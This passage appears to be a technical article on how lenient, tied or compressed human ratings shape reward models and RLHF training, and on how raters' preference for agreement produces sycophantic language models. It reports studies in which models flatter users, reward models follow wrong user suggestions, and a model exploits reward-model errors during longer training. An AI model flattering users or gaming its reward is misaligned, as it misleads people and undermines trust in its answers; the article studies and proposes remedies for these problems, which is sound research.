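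The trainers' motives may not carry over to people who rate language models either. People in these experiments watched a single learner respond to them and could see it struggle. A paid rater who compares two answers from an unnamed model doesn't see a learner to encourage. A user who clicks a thumbs-up during a conversation is more like the kitchen robot's trainers. The experiments were also small and lasted minutes or hours, so they can't show whether people become more generous to a machine over months of use.

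The finding that people judge a learner against its recent behaviour probably matters more for language models. Users who are used to a better chatbot may give a thumbs-down to an answer they would have welcomed a year earlier. Training a reward model on both years' ratings would then mix two standards and make the older, weaker answers look better than they were. Pairwise comparisons largely avoid this problem if the rater sees both answers at the same time.

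## What compressed ratings do to a reward model

A rater who adds the same amount to every rating does not harm a reward model trained on comparisons, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores.

A constant added to every score also cancels when developers train the language model. In the idealised solution that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the constant multiplies every answer's weight, exp(β × reward), by the same factor, and rescaling the probabilities removes that factor. If β is 1 and two equally likely answers have rewards of 1 and 0, their weights are 2.72 and 1, which gives probabilities of 73% and 27%. If both rewards rise by 3, the weights become 54.6 and 20.1, but the probabilities stay the same. Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, so a constant makes no difference there either. These results apply to single answers;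 in a task with many steps, such as the robot's maze, a constant can change which behaviour gets the most reward.

The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. In *HelpSteer2*, a paper on NVIDIA's dataset of human-rated answers for training reward models, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves a Bradley-Terry reward model equivalent to the original. Raters can therefore be generous about poems and strict about essays without affecting which poem or which essay ranks highest, but a poem that scores 4 isn't necessarily better than an essay that scores 2.

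### Raters with different standards

Uniform leniency becomes a problem again when a developer pools marks from raters who are lenient to different degrees. Suppose Anna gives answers the marks they deserve and Ben adds two points to each. Answer A deserves 3 and answer B deserves 2. If Anna marks only A and Ben marks only B, A gets 3 and B gets 4, so the worse answer scores higher. If they both mark both answers, A averages 4 and B averages 3, which is the right order.

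With any number of raters like Anna and Ben,

difference in average marks = true difference + 2 × (Ben-like share of A's marks − Ben-like share of B's marks).

The share of generous raters evens out across answers if many randomly chosen raters mark each one, but human marks are expensive. HelpSteer2 had about 3.4 raters per answer. NVIDIA therefore had each rater mark both answers to a prompt, one after the other, so that the rater's generosity applied to both.

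If a lenient rater raises the marks of two answers to the same prompt equally, their order stays the same. A reward model trained to predict the marks themselves could still go wrong if the lenient raters mostly handled one subject, because it would learn that answers on that subject are better. A developer can subtract each rater's average from that rater's marks, but this also removes real differences in quality if some raters saw better answers than others.

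### Ties at the top of the scale

Leniency also matters once marks reach the top of the scale. If a share s of marks are perfect, two answers picked at random both have perfect marks with probability s². On the online labour market, the share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%. The table shows how the same rise would affect random pairs of answers.

| Share of perfect marks | Both answers perfect | One perfect | Neither perfect |
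|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 11% | 44% | 45% |
| 85% | 72% | 26% | 2% |

When 85% of answers get the top rating, a developer has to collect about three times as many pairs as at 33% to get the same number that aren't tied at the top. The remaining pairs are also less varied, since 92% of them compare a top-rated answer with a lower-rated one. A reward model can learn from them to recognise a flawed answer, but hardly anything about which of two good answers is better. Real datasets could have even more ties, because two answers to the same easy prompt are likely to both be good.

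The simplest way to handle ties is to drop them. When NVIDIA's researchers turned the ratings in HelpSteer2 into pairs for one training method, they discarded pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. That left 7,221 of roughly 10,150 training pairs, a loss of about 29%. Dropping a tie discards a real difference if the rating ceiling caused the tie, and if the answers were equal, the reward model never learns this and may score them far apart.

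Reward models seem to have trouble scoring equally good answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports an experiment in which 25 people rated each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts. The scores of six leading reward models correlated less with the average human rating among answers of similar quality than across the whole set. Some drop is inevitable, since any correlation weakens when the range narrows. But a language model trained on such scores may learn to prefer one of several answers that people like equally.

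Developers can instead count a tie as half a win for each answer, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) says earlier chatbot rankings did. This correctly pulls the scores of equal answers together, but it also shrinks the gap between answers whose difference the ceiling has hidden. Suppose raters would choose A over B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of one point. If 72% of their verdicts are ties at the ceiling and the rest split 73 to 27, A gets about 56% of the wins, and the reward model learns a gap of about 0.26 points.

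A third approach is to give ties their own probability. In a formula that P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper published in 1967, A beats B with probability

πA/(πA + νπB),

where πA and πB are the answers' strengths and ν is at least 1. The chance that B beats A has the same form, and whatever remains is the chance of a tie. With ν at 3, equally strong answers tie half the time. If A scores one point higher, it wins about 48% of the time and they tie about 42% of the time. With ν at 1 there are no ties and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts this formula, and a similar one by Roger Davidson, to train language models directly on preferences.

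Under both formulas, ties are most likely when answers are close in quality. With a ceiling, ties also depend on how good the answers are. If marks stop at 5, answers worth 5 and 6 tie, while answers worth 2 and 3 don't, although the gap is the same. Formulas that use only the gap give both pairs the same chance of a tie.

Data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, also cast some doubt on the assumption. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined three sets of these votes, in which 30–40% were draws. Draws were about 37% more likely on very easy prompts and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, but hardly more likely when the two models had similar ratings. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes, draws included, by 0.5–3% on average, depending on the rating system.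 But these findings concern models rather than individual answers. If a weak model and a strong one both answer an easy question perfectly, a draw is the correct vote.

An explicit formula for ties may not be worth the trouble. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from modelling ties, but its experiments had no human-labelled data with ties. In a different setting, *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) found that Davidson's formula fitted the results worse than simple rules such as splitting or dropping ties.

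### Why a flat reward slows learning

Even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can train a language model poorly if its scores are too close together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this with reward variance, which measures how widely the scores vary among answers that the language model is likely to write. The more an answer outscores the alternatives, the more RLHF raises its probability, so if all the likely answers score almost the same, each adjustment is tiny.

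Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance falls to a thousandth of its original value, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. The same limit applies to improving the true quality of the answers, so a reward model that ranks answers accurately doesn't avoid it.

They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A reward model called ArmoRM stood in for human judgement and supplied the "true" scores. They trained five ordinary reward models, which ordered between 59% and 66% of the language model's own answer pairs correctly. They made a sixth by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order, so it ordered every pair correctly. Its reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. The language model improved significantly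 more slowly with the sixth reward model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the true scores.

That advantage doesn't necessarily last. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell, because the language model began to exploit their mistakes. The experiment also used artificially compressed scores rather than ratings from lenient people, so it shows that compression can slow training, but not how much lenient raters slow it in practice.

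The effect of compression depends on whether it shrinks all the gaps between scores equally. If it does, a developer can reverse it by rescaling the scores. Razin and colleagues, for example, put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A ceiling on scores preserves the gap between bad and good answers but removes the gap between good and excellent ones. A weak language model can still learn from these scores because it writes both bad and good answers, but a strong one writes mostly good answers, which all score about the same. Razin and colleagues proved more generally that, with the same reward model, one language model can learn quickly and another very slowly.

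Best-of-N selection is an exception because it uses only the order of the scores. With a perfectly accurate reward model, it always selects the best answer, however small the gaps between scores. But if the ceiling has produced exact ties, the choice among the tied answers is arbitrary.

### Groups of answers with equal rewards

The problem is easiest to see in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm. The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm judges each one against the rest of the group:

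advantage = (reward − group average)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect. But if all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out. This is true even if every answer in the group is unsafe, according to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026). Only the penalty for moving away from the starting model still has an effect.

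Suppose an answer is rewarded only if it gets a perfect mark, and each group has eight answers. If each answer independently has an 85% chance of a perfect mark, all eight get perfect marks in 27% of groups. At 98%, this happens in 85% of groups. The other groups also provide a weaker learning signal as perfect marks become more common. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that the signal is strongest when half the answers succeed.

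The safety researchers think this affected their own experiment. They used only 30 prompts, each about 80 times. A prompt stopped contributing once all its answers scored the same, so the few remaining prompts dominated the training. The researchers didn't report how many groups of answers had equal rewards, so this explanation is plausible but unmeasured.

A reward model that gives finely graded scores will rarely produce exact ties, but GRPO can then exaggerate small differences. If two answers score 4.99 and 5.01, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of −1 and +1, just as it would for scores of 1 and 5. If the gap is only noise, the algorithm trains on it as strongly as it would on a real difference.

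Developers have several ways to deal with groups with equal rewards. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes methods that replace such groups with new ones, skip prompts likely to produce them, or base the advantage on how uncertain the model was about each word. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses the effect of adding invented answers with zero reward. Adding one invented answer to eight perfect ones gives each perfect answer an advantage of about 0.33, and adding eight raises it to about 0.97. But the perfect answers all get the same advantage, so the model still doesn't learn which of them is best, and the paper concludes that a larger advantage doesn't improve performance.

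These workarounds suit maths problems, where a group of perfect rewards usually means the model has already learned to solve them. When marks are lenient, the eight answers may differ a great deal, and skipping the prompt prevents the model from learning from those differences.

### Preference strength in real datasets

Meta's raters expressed weaker preferences over time as the company trained its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Raters chose the better of two answers and stated whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". The share of negligible or unsure verdicts rose sharply from batch to batch, while the share of "significantly better" fell. Meta attributed the change to its models improving, so that raters often had to choose between two equally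 good answers.

Meta also measured how often its reward models agreed with the raters' choices. A coin flip would agree 50% of the time.

| Raters' verdict on the chosen answer | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

The low figures in the last row are partly due to the raters, who also agree less with one another about close pairs. No model can reliably predict a choice that is close to random. Meta tried to use the strength of each preference by training the helpfulness model to leave a larger gap between scores when it was stronger. With the larger version of this gap, agreement rose from 79.1% to 80.7% on the clearest pairs but fell from 54.5% to 54.3% on the closest ones. The scores also moved towards the two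 extremes, which Meta thought could cause trouble in later training.

More recent data don't show a steady shift towards ties. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes about 40,000 comparisons of answers from 17 language models. In general conversation, science and programming, verdicts clustered around "better" for one answer or the other, with fewer in the middle. In the multilingual part, near-ties were the most common result, as in NVIDIA's previous comparison set.

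Part of the difference may come from the raters. Scale AI supplied the raters for the first three subjects, and another company, Translated, supplied those for the multilingual part. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the answers differed less. Since the company and the prompts changed together, the data can't separate the two explanations.

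### Lenient raters or similar answers

Ratings can cluster because raters are lenient or because the answers are similar in quality. A better scale can reveal differences that leniency has hidden, but if the answers are equally good, developers need harder prompts or more varied answers.

Answers from different models have in some respects become so similar that a rater can give two of them the same mark without being lenient. *Artificial Hivemind* had 25 models write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Almost all the answers fell into two groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Across the paper's prompts, the average similarity in meaning between answers from different models was measured at 71% to 82%.

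On a scale from 0 to 4, the average coherence rating rose from 3.30 in HelpSteer to 3.64 in HelpSteer2, and the ratings became less spread out. The average helpfulness rating barely changed, from 2.79 to 2.87, and those ratings became more spread out. If raters had simply become more generous, they would probably have raised both averages. Wang and colleagues conclude that coherence is no longer difficult for stronger models, which fits the figures, although the two datasets also used different prompts and HelpSteer2 had many more raters.

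A more direct test is to have people compare answers that received the same mark. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) did this with the HelpSteer2 answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Raters had to pick a winner unless both answers were too poor to compare. Among pairs with equal helpfulness marks, 45.5% had a consistent winner, which suggests that the marks did not capture many real differences.

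Some of those winners must be due to chance. Three raters choosing at random between two answers all pick the same one a quarter of the time. If every pair had three raters, and they always agreed when there was a real difference, a real difference in only about 27% of the tied pairs would be enough to produce the 45.5%. Some pairs had up to five raters, and the researchers kept the three most similar verdicts. When five raters each slightly prefer one answer or the other at random, at least three always agree, so the true share of tied pairs with a real difference could be even lower.

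A developer could mix the same old answers into every new batch to tell whether raters are becoming more lenient or answers are becoming more alike. If the old answers' ratings rise, raters have become more lenient. If ratings and preferences for the old answers stay the same while new pairs produce more ties, the new answers are probably more alike.

### Marks or comparisons

When ratings have reached the top of the scale, an obvious remedy is to have people compare answers instead. The NVIDIA data allow an unusually fair test of this because people both rated and compared the same answers. The two methods gave largely similar results, and the strength of a preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings.

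Comparisons were initially not much more reliable than helpfulness marks. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, raters scored 0.49 for comparisons and 0.47 for marks. Clearer guidelines, quality checks and the removal of outlying ratings raised the figure for marks to 0.79, but the process discarded about half of all the ratings. The researchers raised the figure for comparisons to 0.88 by removing outlying verdicts, pairs with strong disagreement, and the 22% of pairs whose verdicts averaged out to zero, which were ties that the forced choice had hidden.

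Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on both kinds of data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known winner. A model trained to predict helpfulness marks chose the winner 93.0% of the time, compared with 91.5% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons. Giving more weight to strong preferences raised the Bradley-Terry score to 92.7%. The best result, 94.1%, came from training on marks first and then on weighted comparisons, with a further adjustment at the end. These gaps are small, and RewardBench has known flaws, including formatting clues in some answers. But the results give no reason to think that comparisons are always better than carefully collected marks.

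Comparisons also become expensive when answers are close. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, considers how many votes are needed to find out which of two models people prefer. If they prefer one with probability 0.5 + δ, a developer needs about

2.63/δ²

votes for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. For a model that wins 82% of the time, 26 votes are enough. For one that wins 56% of the time, the number is about 730. Halving the margin quadruples the cost, and this calculation leaves out ties, which would raise it further.

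On Chatbot Arena, 17.6% of model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes had a margin of 0.10 or less. The share was 41% on a similar platform for code. Lee warns that when a comparison finds no clear winner, the models may not be equal, because there may have been too few votes.

### What comparisons leave out

A comparison can show which of two answers is better, but not by how much. If a developer can either fix a dangerous medical error or polish the style of two harmless answers, counting comparisons favors the style changes two to one. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the best model available, because the data don't determine how to make such trade-offs.

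The Bradley-Terry model estimates how much better one answer is than another from how often raters choose it. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without a glaring spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice. The model would treat these improvements as equally large.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five people how much they would pay for the better of two answers, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. The raters estimated that this took 6–10% longer than just choosing the better answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less error than one trained on choices. The first model would be expected to do better, since it had trained on the same kind of data it had to predict, but language models trained on the amounts also did better on a separate test. However, nobody had to pay, and amounts of money can inflate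 or bunch together just as ratings can. The researchers divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which corrects for raters who use large numbers but not for a rater who values every improvement about the same.

Comparisons also don't show whether the winner is good. In 35% of the safety comparisons for Llama 2, both answers were unsafe, but raters still had to choose one. Meta therefore recorded separately whether each answer was safe. NVIDIA let its raters reject both answers and excluded those ratings from training.

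Forcing raters to choose between answers doesn't stop them from being more lenient toward agreeable ones, and the reward model will learn that preference as if it were a difference in quality.

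## How a preference for agreement becomes sycophancy

Comparing two answers cancels only the generosity that a rater shows to both. If one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, only the first gets extra credit for agreement, so that credit remains in the difference between their scores. The selectively lenient rater in the antibiotics example would therefore still choose an agreeing answer over the best one.

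Collecting more votes doesn't solve the problem, because averaging over many raters cancels out their random mistakes but not a preference that most of them share. If 62% of raters choose the agreeing answer because it agrees, a million votes would only give a more precise estimate of that 62%.

### From raters' choices to a tilted reward

Shapira and colleagues analyse how a preference for agreement passes from raters to the reward model and then to the language model. For prompts that contain a false belief, they divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it.

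Only mixed pairs, with one agreeing and one correcting answer, can push the scores of the two groups apart. In a pair of agreeing answers, both get the extra credit and it cancels. For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer. The log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), are the score gap that the Bradley-Terry formula needs to produce that probability. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds over all mixed pairs, giving more weight to answers that the starting model writes more often. If the formula fits the raters' choices exactly and the data are unlimited,

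average log-odds on mixed pairs = average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers.

If this number is positive, the reward model has a reward tilt, meaning it scores agreeing with the false belief higher on average than correcting it.

Agreeing answers can win most mixed pairs without the reward favouring agreement. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each have a 60% chance of beating a correction, while the other 10% are so bad that they each have only a 1% chance. Agreeing answers then win about 54% of mixed pairs. But their average log-odds of winning are −0.09 (+0.41 for the ordinary answers and −4.6 for the bad ones), so the reward slightly favours correction. Raters who punish the worst flattery severely can therefore offset a mild general preference for agreement.

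Real choices never fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly. Shapira and colleagues proved that positive average log-odds still guarantee a tilt toward agreement if they are large enough, and that how large depends on how badly the reward model fits the mixed pairs. When the average is positive but too small, the scores can tilt the other way. In a case they constructed with four possible answers, the average was +0.32, but the best-fitting scores favoured correction by 0.07.

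### From a tilted reward to a sycophantic model

For a single prompt, the effect of training on agreement depends on a covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. In the idealised version of RLHF,

change in agreement rate = covariance of A and exp(β × reward) / average of exp(β × reward),

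where the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's answers. Agreement becomes more common if the agreeing answers tend to have the larger weights. When the optimisation pressure β is small, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and the direction of the change depends only on which group has the higher average reward. Under weak pressure, then, a reward tilt is enough to make the model more sycophantic on that prompt.

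Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief 40% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 62 to 38. The log-odds are ln(62/38), or about 0.5. For simplicity, let every agreeing answer score 0.5 and every correcting answer score 0. With β at 2, the weight of an agreeing answer is exp(2 × 0.5) = 2.72 and the weight of a correcting answer is 1, so

agreement after training = (0.4 × 2.72)/(0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 64%.

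With the same raters, agreement rises with the pressure:

| Optimisation pressure β | Raters who prefer the agreeing answer | How often the model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 62% | 40% |
| 1 | 62% | 52% |
| 2 | 62% | 64% |
| 4 | 62% | 83% |
| 8 | 62% | 97% |

Adding a constant to both scores doesn't change the difference between them, so agreement at β = 2 stays at 64%. Subtracting 0.5 from only the agreeing answer's score makes the two scores equal, and agreement returns to 40%.

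The effect also depends on the starting model. If it agreed with the false belief only 1% of the time, the same reward and pressure would raise that to less than 3%. This training amplifies a habit the model already has, so it has little to amplify in a model that firmly rejects the belief.

Best-of-N selection works similarly, but the size of the score gap drops out. For each answer, let U be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. Shapira and colleagues proved that

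change in agreement rate = N × covariance of A and U^(N−1).

In the example, every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, so the user receives a correction only if all N answers are corrections. The probability that the user receives an agreeing answer is therefore 1 − 0.6^N, which is 64% for two answers, 87% for four and 98% for eight. In practice, the scores of agreeing and correcting answers overlap, which weakens the effect.

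The average reward is a less reliable predictor of training's effect when the pressure is strong. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreement has the higher average, 1 compared with 0.5, and training with β at 0.1 raises the share of agreeing answers from 40% to about 41%. With β at 1, that share falls to about 10%, because the rare excellent correction has a weight of 148 and an agreeing answer has a weight of only 2.7. Conversely, a few flattering answers with very high scores could make a strongly trained model sycophantic on a prompt where correction has the higher average reward, and a developer who checked only the averages would miss it.

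### How people rate flattering answers

The 62 to 38 split is invented, and the theorems don't establish that real raters favour agreement. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues provided early evidence that they do in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which analysed existing preference data. According to Shapira and colleagues, raters were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. This kind of analysis can't rule out that the matching answers were better in some way nobody had measured.

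In an experiment, researchers can control which answers flatter. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments, with 1,604 participants in total. In the first, 804 people read about a personal conflict in which readers of an online forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then saw an AI reply that either supported the writer or sided with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set whether the chatbot would endorse what the user had done.

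In both experiments, people rated the quality of the flattering replies about 9% higher, trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have kept the flattering version, even though it seems to have made people worse at handling the conflict. After the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

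These results support selective leniency more directly than anything in the preference data, but they don't establish the true figure, which may or may not be 62%. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so nobody had to choose between flattery and criticism. A direct comparison might make the flattery more obvious or the criticism more unpleasant. The participants were also ordinary users without a rater's training or guidelines. Finally, the replies endorsed people's conduct, while the theorems concern agreement with false beliefs. Raters who like being told they behaved well may be stricter about factual errors, such as a wrong date.

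Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. When the models answered forum posts whose writers other users had voted to be in the wrong, they said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. We would expect this if training on human approval had amplified a preference for flattery, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that training from habits the models learned in pretraining.

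### Whose prompt, and in what state of mind

Raters could favour an agreeing answer because they find it kinder or more supportive, even if they know that the user is mistaken. Or they may share the user's mistake, in which case the agreeing answer looks correct to them.

If shared mistakes cause much of the problem, it should be worst when people rate answers to their own prompts. A user who believes that antibiotics cure colds will mark down a correction, whereas an independent rater may know better. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on users' ratings of their own conversations makes models more sycophantic than training on independent raters' judgements. ChatGPT users rate answers to their own prompts when they click thumbs-up, as they did before the GPT-4o episode.

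The conjecture is plausible, but Shapira and colleagues didn't test it. Cheng's two experiments allow a rough comparison, since people in one read about a stranger's conflict and people in the other discussed their own. The advantage in rated quality was about 9% in both, which gives no sign that personal involvement makes a large difference. But this isn't a fair test, because the people reading about a stranger had to imagine themselves in the stranger's place, and the experiments differed in many other ways. A proper test would give the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to other people, and compare how often each group chose the agreeing one. Independent raters would still not remove the bias completely, because many misconceptions are common, and raters who don't share them may still choose the agreeing answer out of kindness.

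*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long periods of stressful work could also change what raters reward, for example by leading them to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. This would differ from a preference for agreement because a rater can prefer a comforting answer whether or not it agrees with the user.

Suppose rested raters choose the more comforting of two answers half the time and exhausted raters choose it 60% of the time. If half of all ratings come from exhausted raters, the comforting answer wins 55% of the votes, and the reward model learns a gap of about 0.2 points. Collecting more votes from the same workplace would only confirm that gap. Developers often check quality by measuring whether raters agree, but raters who work under the same conditions may all shift toward the comforting answer.

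Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, with five predictions and a plan for auditing public models. Most public evidence of psychological strain among such workers comes from people who label harmful content, and much less comes from people who compare chatbot answers. Preference datasets also rarely record how long a rater had been working or what they had seen before. An audit of finished models could find the predicted style of answer, but that style could have many other causes. Developers who hold the raters' work records could test the idea much more directly by having the same people judge the same pairs early and late in a shift.

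### Reward tilt in existing reward models

To find out how common reward tilt is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's opinion to factual questions. One question was whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, followed by "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. They scored all 128 with publicly available reward models.

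Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The figure was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On the remaining 60–70% of prompts, truthful correction scored higher, so these reward models had not learned a general rule that agreement is good. Stronger optimisation should make a model more truthful on the prompts where correction scored higher.

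Best-of-N selection confirmed this. The researchers split the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied selection to answers from a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts with a reward tilt and decreased on the others. This is good evidence that the tilt predicts whether selection will increase or decrease sycophancy. The evidence on training is weaker. A publicly available model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than its starting point, but the researchers hadn't trained it, so the comparison doesn't show that the tilt they measured was the cause.

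The 30–40% figure is also rough. The researchers produced the two groups of answers by giving the language model different instructions, so the supportive answers may have been warmer or more confident as well as wrong. Some of the preference could be for that style. At least one prompt asks for the model's favourite colour, so it has no false belief to correct.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested newer reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a suggestion from the user and checked whether the scores followed it.

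| Reward model | Followed a wrong suggestion | Followed a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | over 99% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

A perfect reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Even the best of the five followed a wrong suggestion on about a quarter of the questions it had scored correctly without one. Not all of these errors come from a preference for agreement. DeBERTa scored all these questions correctly without a suggestion but only 60% of them when the user suggested the right answer, so its scores evidently change when anything is added to the prompt. The AllenAI model gives much clearer evidence of sycophancy, because it followed nearly every right suggestion and more than half of the wrong ones.

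### Correcting the reward model

The worked example suggests an obvious remedy, which is to subtract the tilt. Shapira and colleagues derived the exact penalty for an agreeing answer on a given prompt. If m1 and m0 are the averages of exp(β × reward) among agreeing and correcting answers,

penalty = (1/β) × ln(m1/m0),

or zero if this is negative. In the example, it is ½ × ln(2.72/1) = 0.5. They proved that, among all models that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model did, this penalty produces the one closest to the ordinary result of RLHF. It thus changes as little as possible of whatever else the training achieved. It also does no more than restore the starting rate, so a model that began by agreeing 40% of the time still does.

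Nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty works better in practice than a cruder one. Shapira and colleagues did not train a language model with it. They cite Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman, who in 2024 reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a signal for agreement from the reward. A different penalty for every prompt would also be impractical, so developers would probably use a single average penalty, which would be too large for some prompts and too small for others.

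Penalizing agreement is difficult because the penalty should apply only where the user is wrong, and it requires a program that can detect agreement. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse a belief by leaving something out. A language model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses.

A developer could instead try to remove the preference from inside the reward model. Fein and colleagues took the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes just before the final score, for answers with and without a certain feature. They averaged the activations for each group, used the difference between the averages as a direction in the space of activations, and removed each answer's component along that direction. This substantially reduced several simpler biases, such as a penalty for expressing uncertainty,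 and lowered accuracy on a general benchmark by less than one percentage point. The method failed for agreement, because they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or accepting other losses. This makes sense, since a user's suggestion is often useful evidence about the answer, and removing its influence on the score would discard that evidence.

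Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, intervene earlier, while the reward model is still learning. A small classifier predicts from the reward model's internal state which answer in a pair is sycophantic, and training penalises the reward model when the classifier succeeds. To test this, they added "Yes, you are right." to some answers in a preference dataset, more often to the winners than to the losers, and then to the losing answers in a test set. In the most heavily contaminated version, an ordinary reward model picked the right winner 79.7% of the time, and theirs did so 86.2% of the time. However, a fixed opening phrase is far easier to detect than real agreement and carries no information about whether the answer is correct, so the method hasn't been tested on the difficulty that made deleting a direction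 fail.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, replace the single opaque score with separate grades for a list of behaviours. They turned the published principles for Anthropic's Claude models into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model grades each answer on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the grades. To grade sycophancy, the grading model compares the answer with answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion, and checks whether the substance changed. This avoids penalising an answer that would have agreed with the user even if the prompt had not included their opinion.

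The researchers estimated the weights from rankings by three language models that had been told to follow the principles. The weight on sycophancy was negative for one model, near zero for another and positive for the third, even though the principles explicitly discourage sycophancy. An AI rater can therefore have the same bias as human raters even when its instructions discourage it, which limits Shapira and colleagues' suggestion that feedback from explicit rules or other models could avoid human raters' biases.

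With a list of weights, a developer can see the problem and change the weight. Gaebler and colleagues increased the penalty on sycophancy and trained models on answers selected with the new reward. They then asked the models to rate a piece of writing after the user had said they liked or disliked it. The difference between the two ratings shrank substantially for all three models, including on a kind of text left out of the training.

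Developers can also rule out a positive weight on sycophancy in advance by constraining the signs of the weights, so that good behaviours can only add to the reward and bad ones can only subtract from it. This prevents the reward from directly favouring sycophancy, but the weight could still be zero, and a related criterion such as warmth could restore some of the preference. Gaebler and colleagues fitted their weights to AI rankings, so they haven't shown how well the method works with human rankings. They also selected from a fixed set of answers, and acknowledge that stronger optimisation might exploit errors in the grading or behaviours missing from the list.

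### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

Removing one bias can make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues showed this in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) by training a small language model with and without a penalty on long answers. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens (words or parts of words) to 170. The model's average stated confidence also rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy about where they started. One plausible reason is that hedges make answers longer and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, so a model trained to be brief drops the hedges first.

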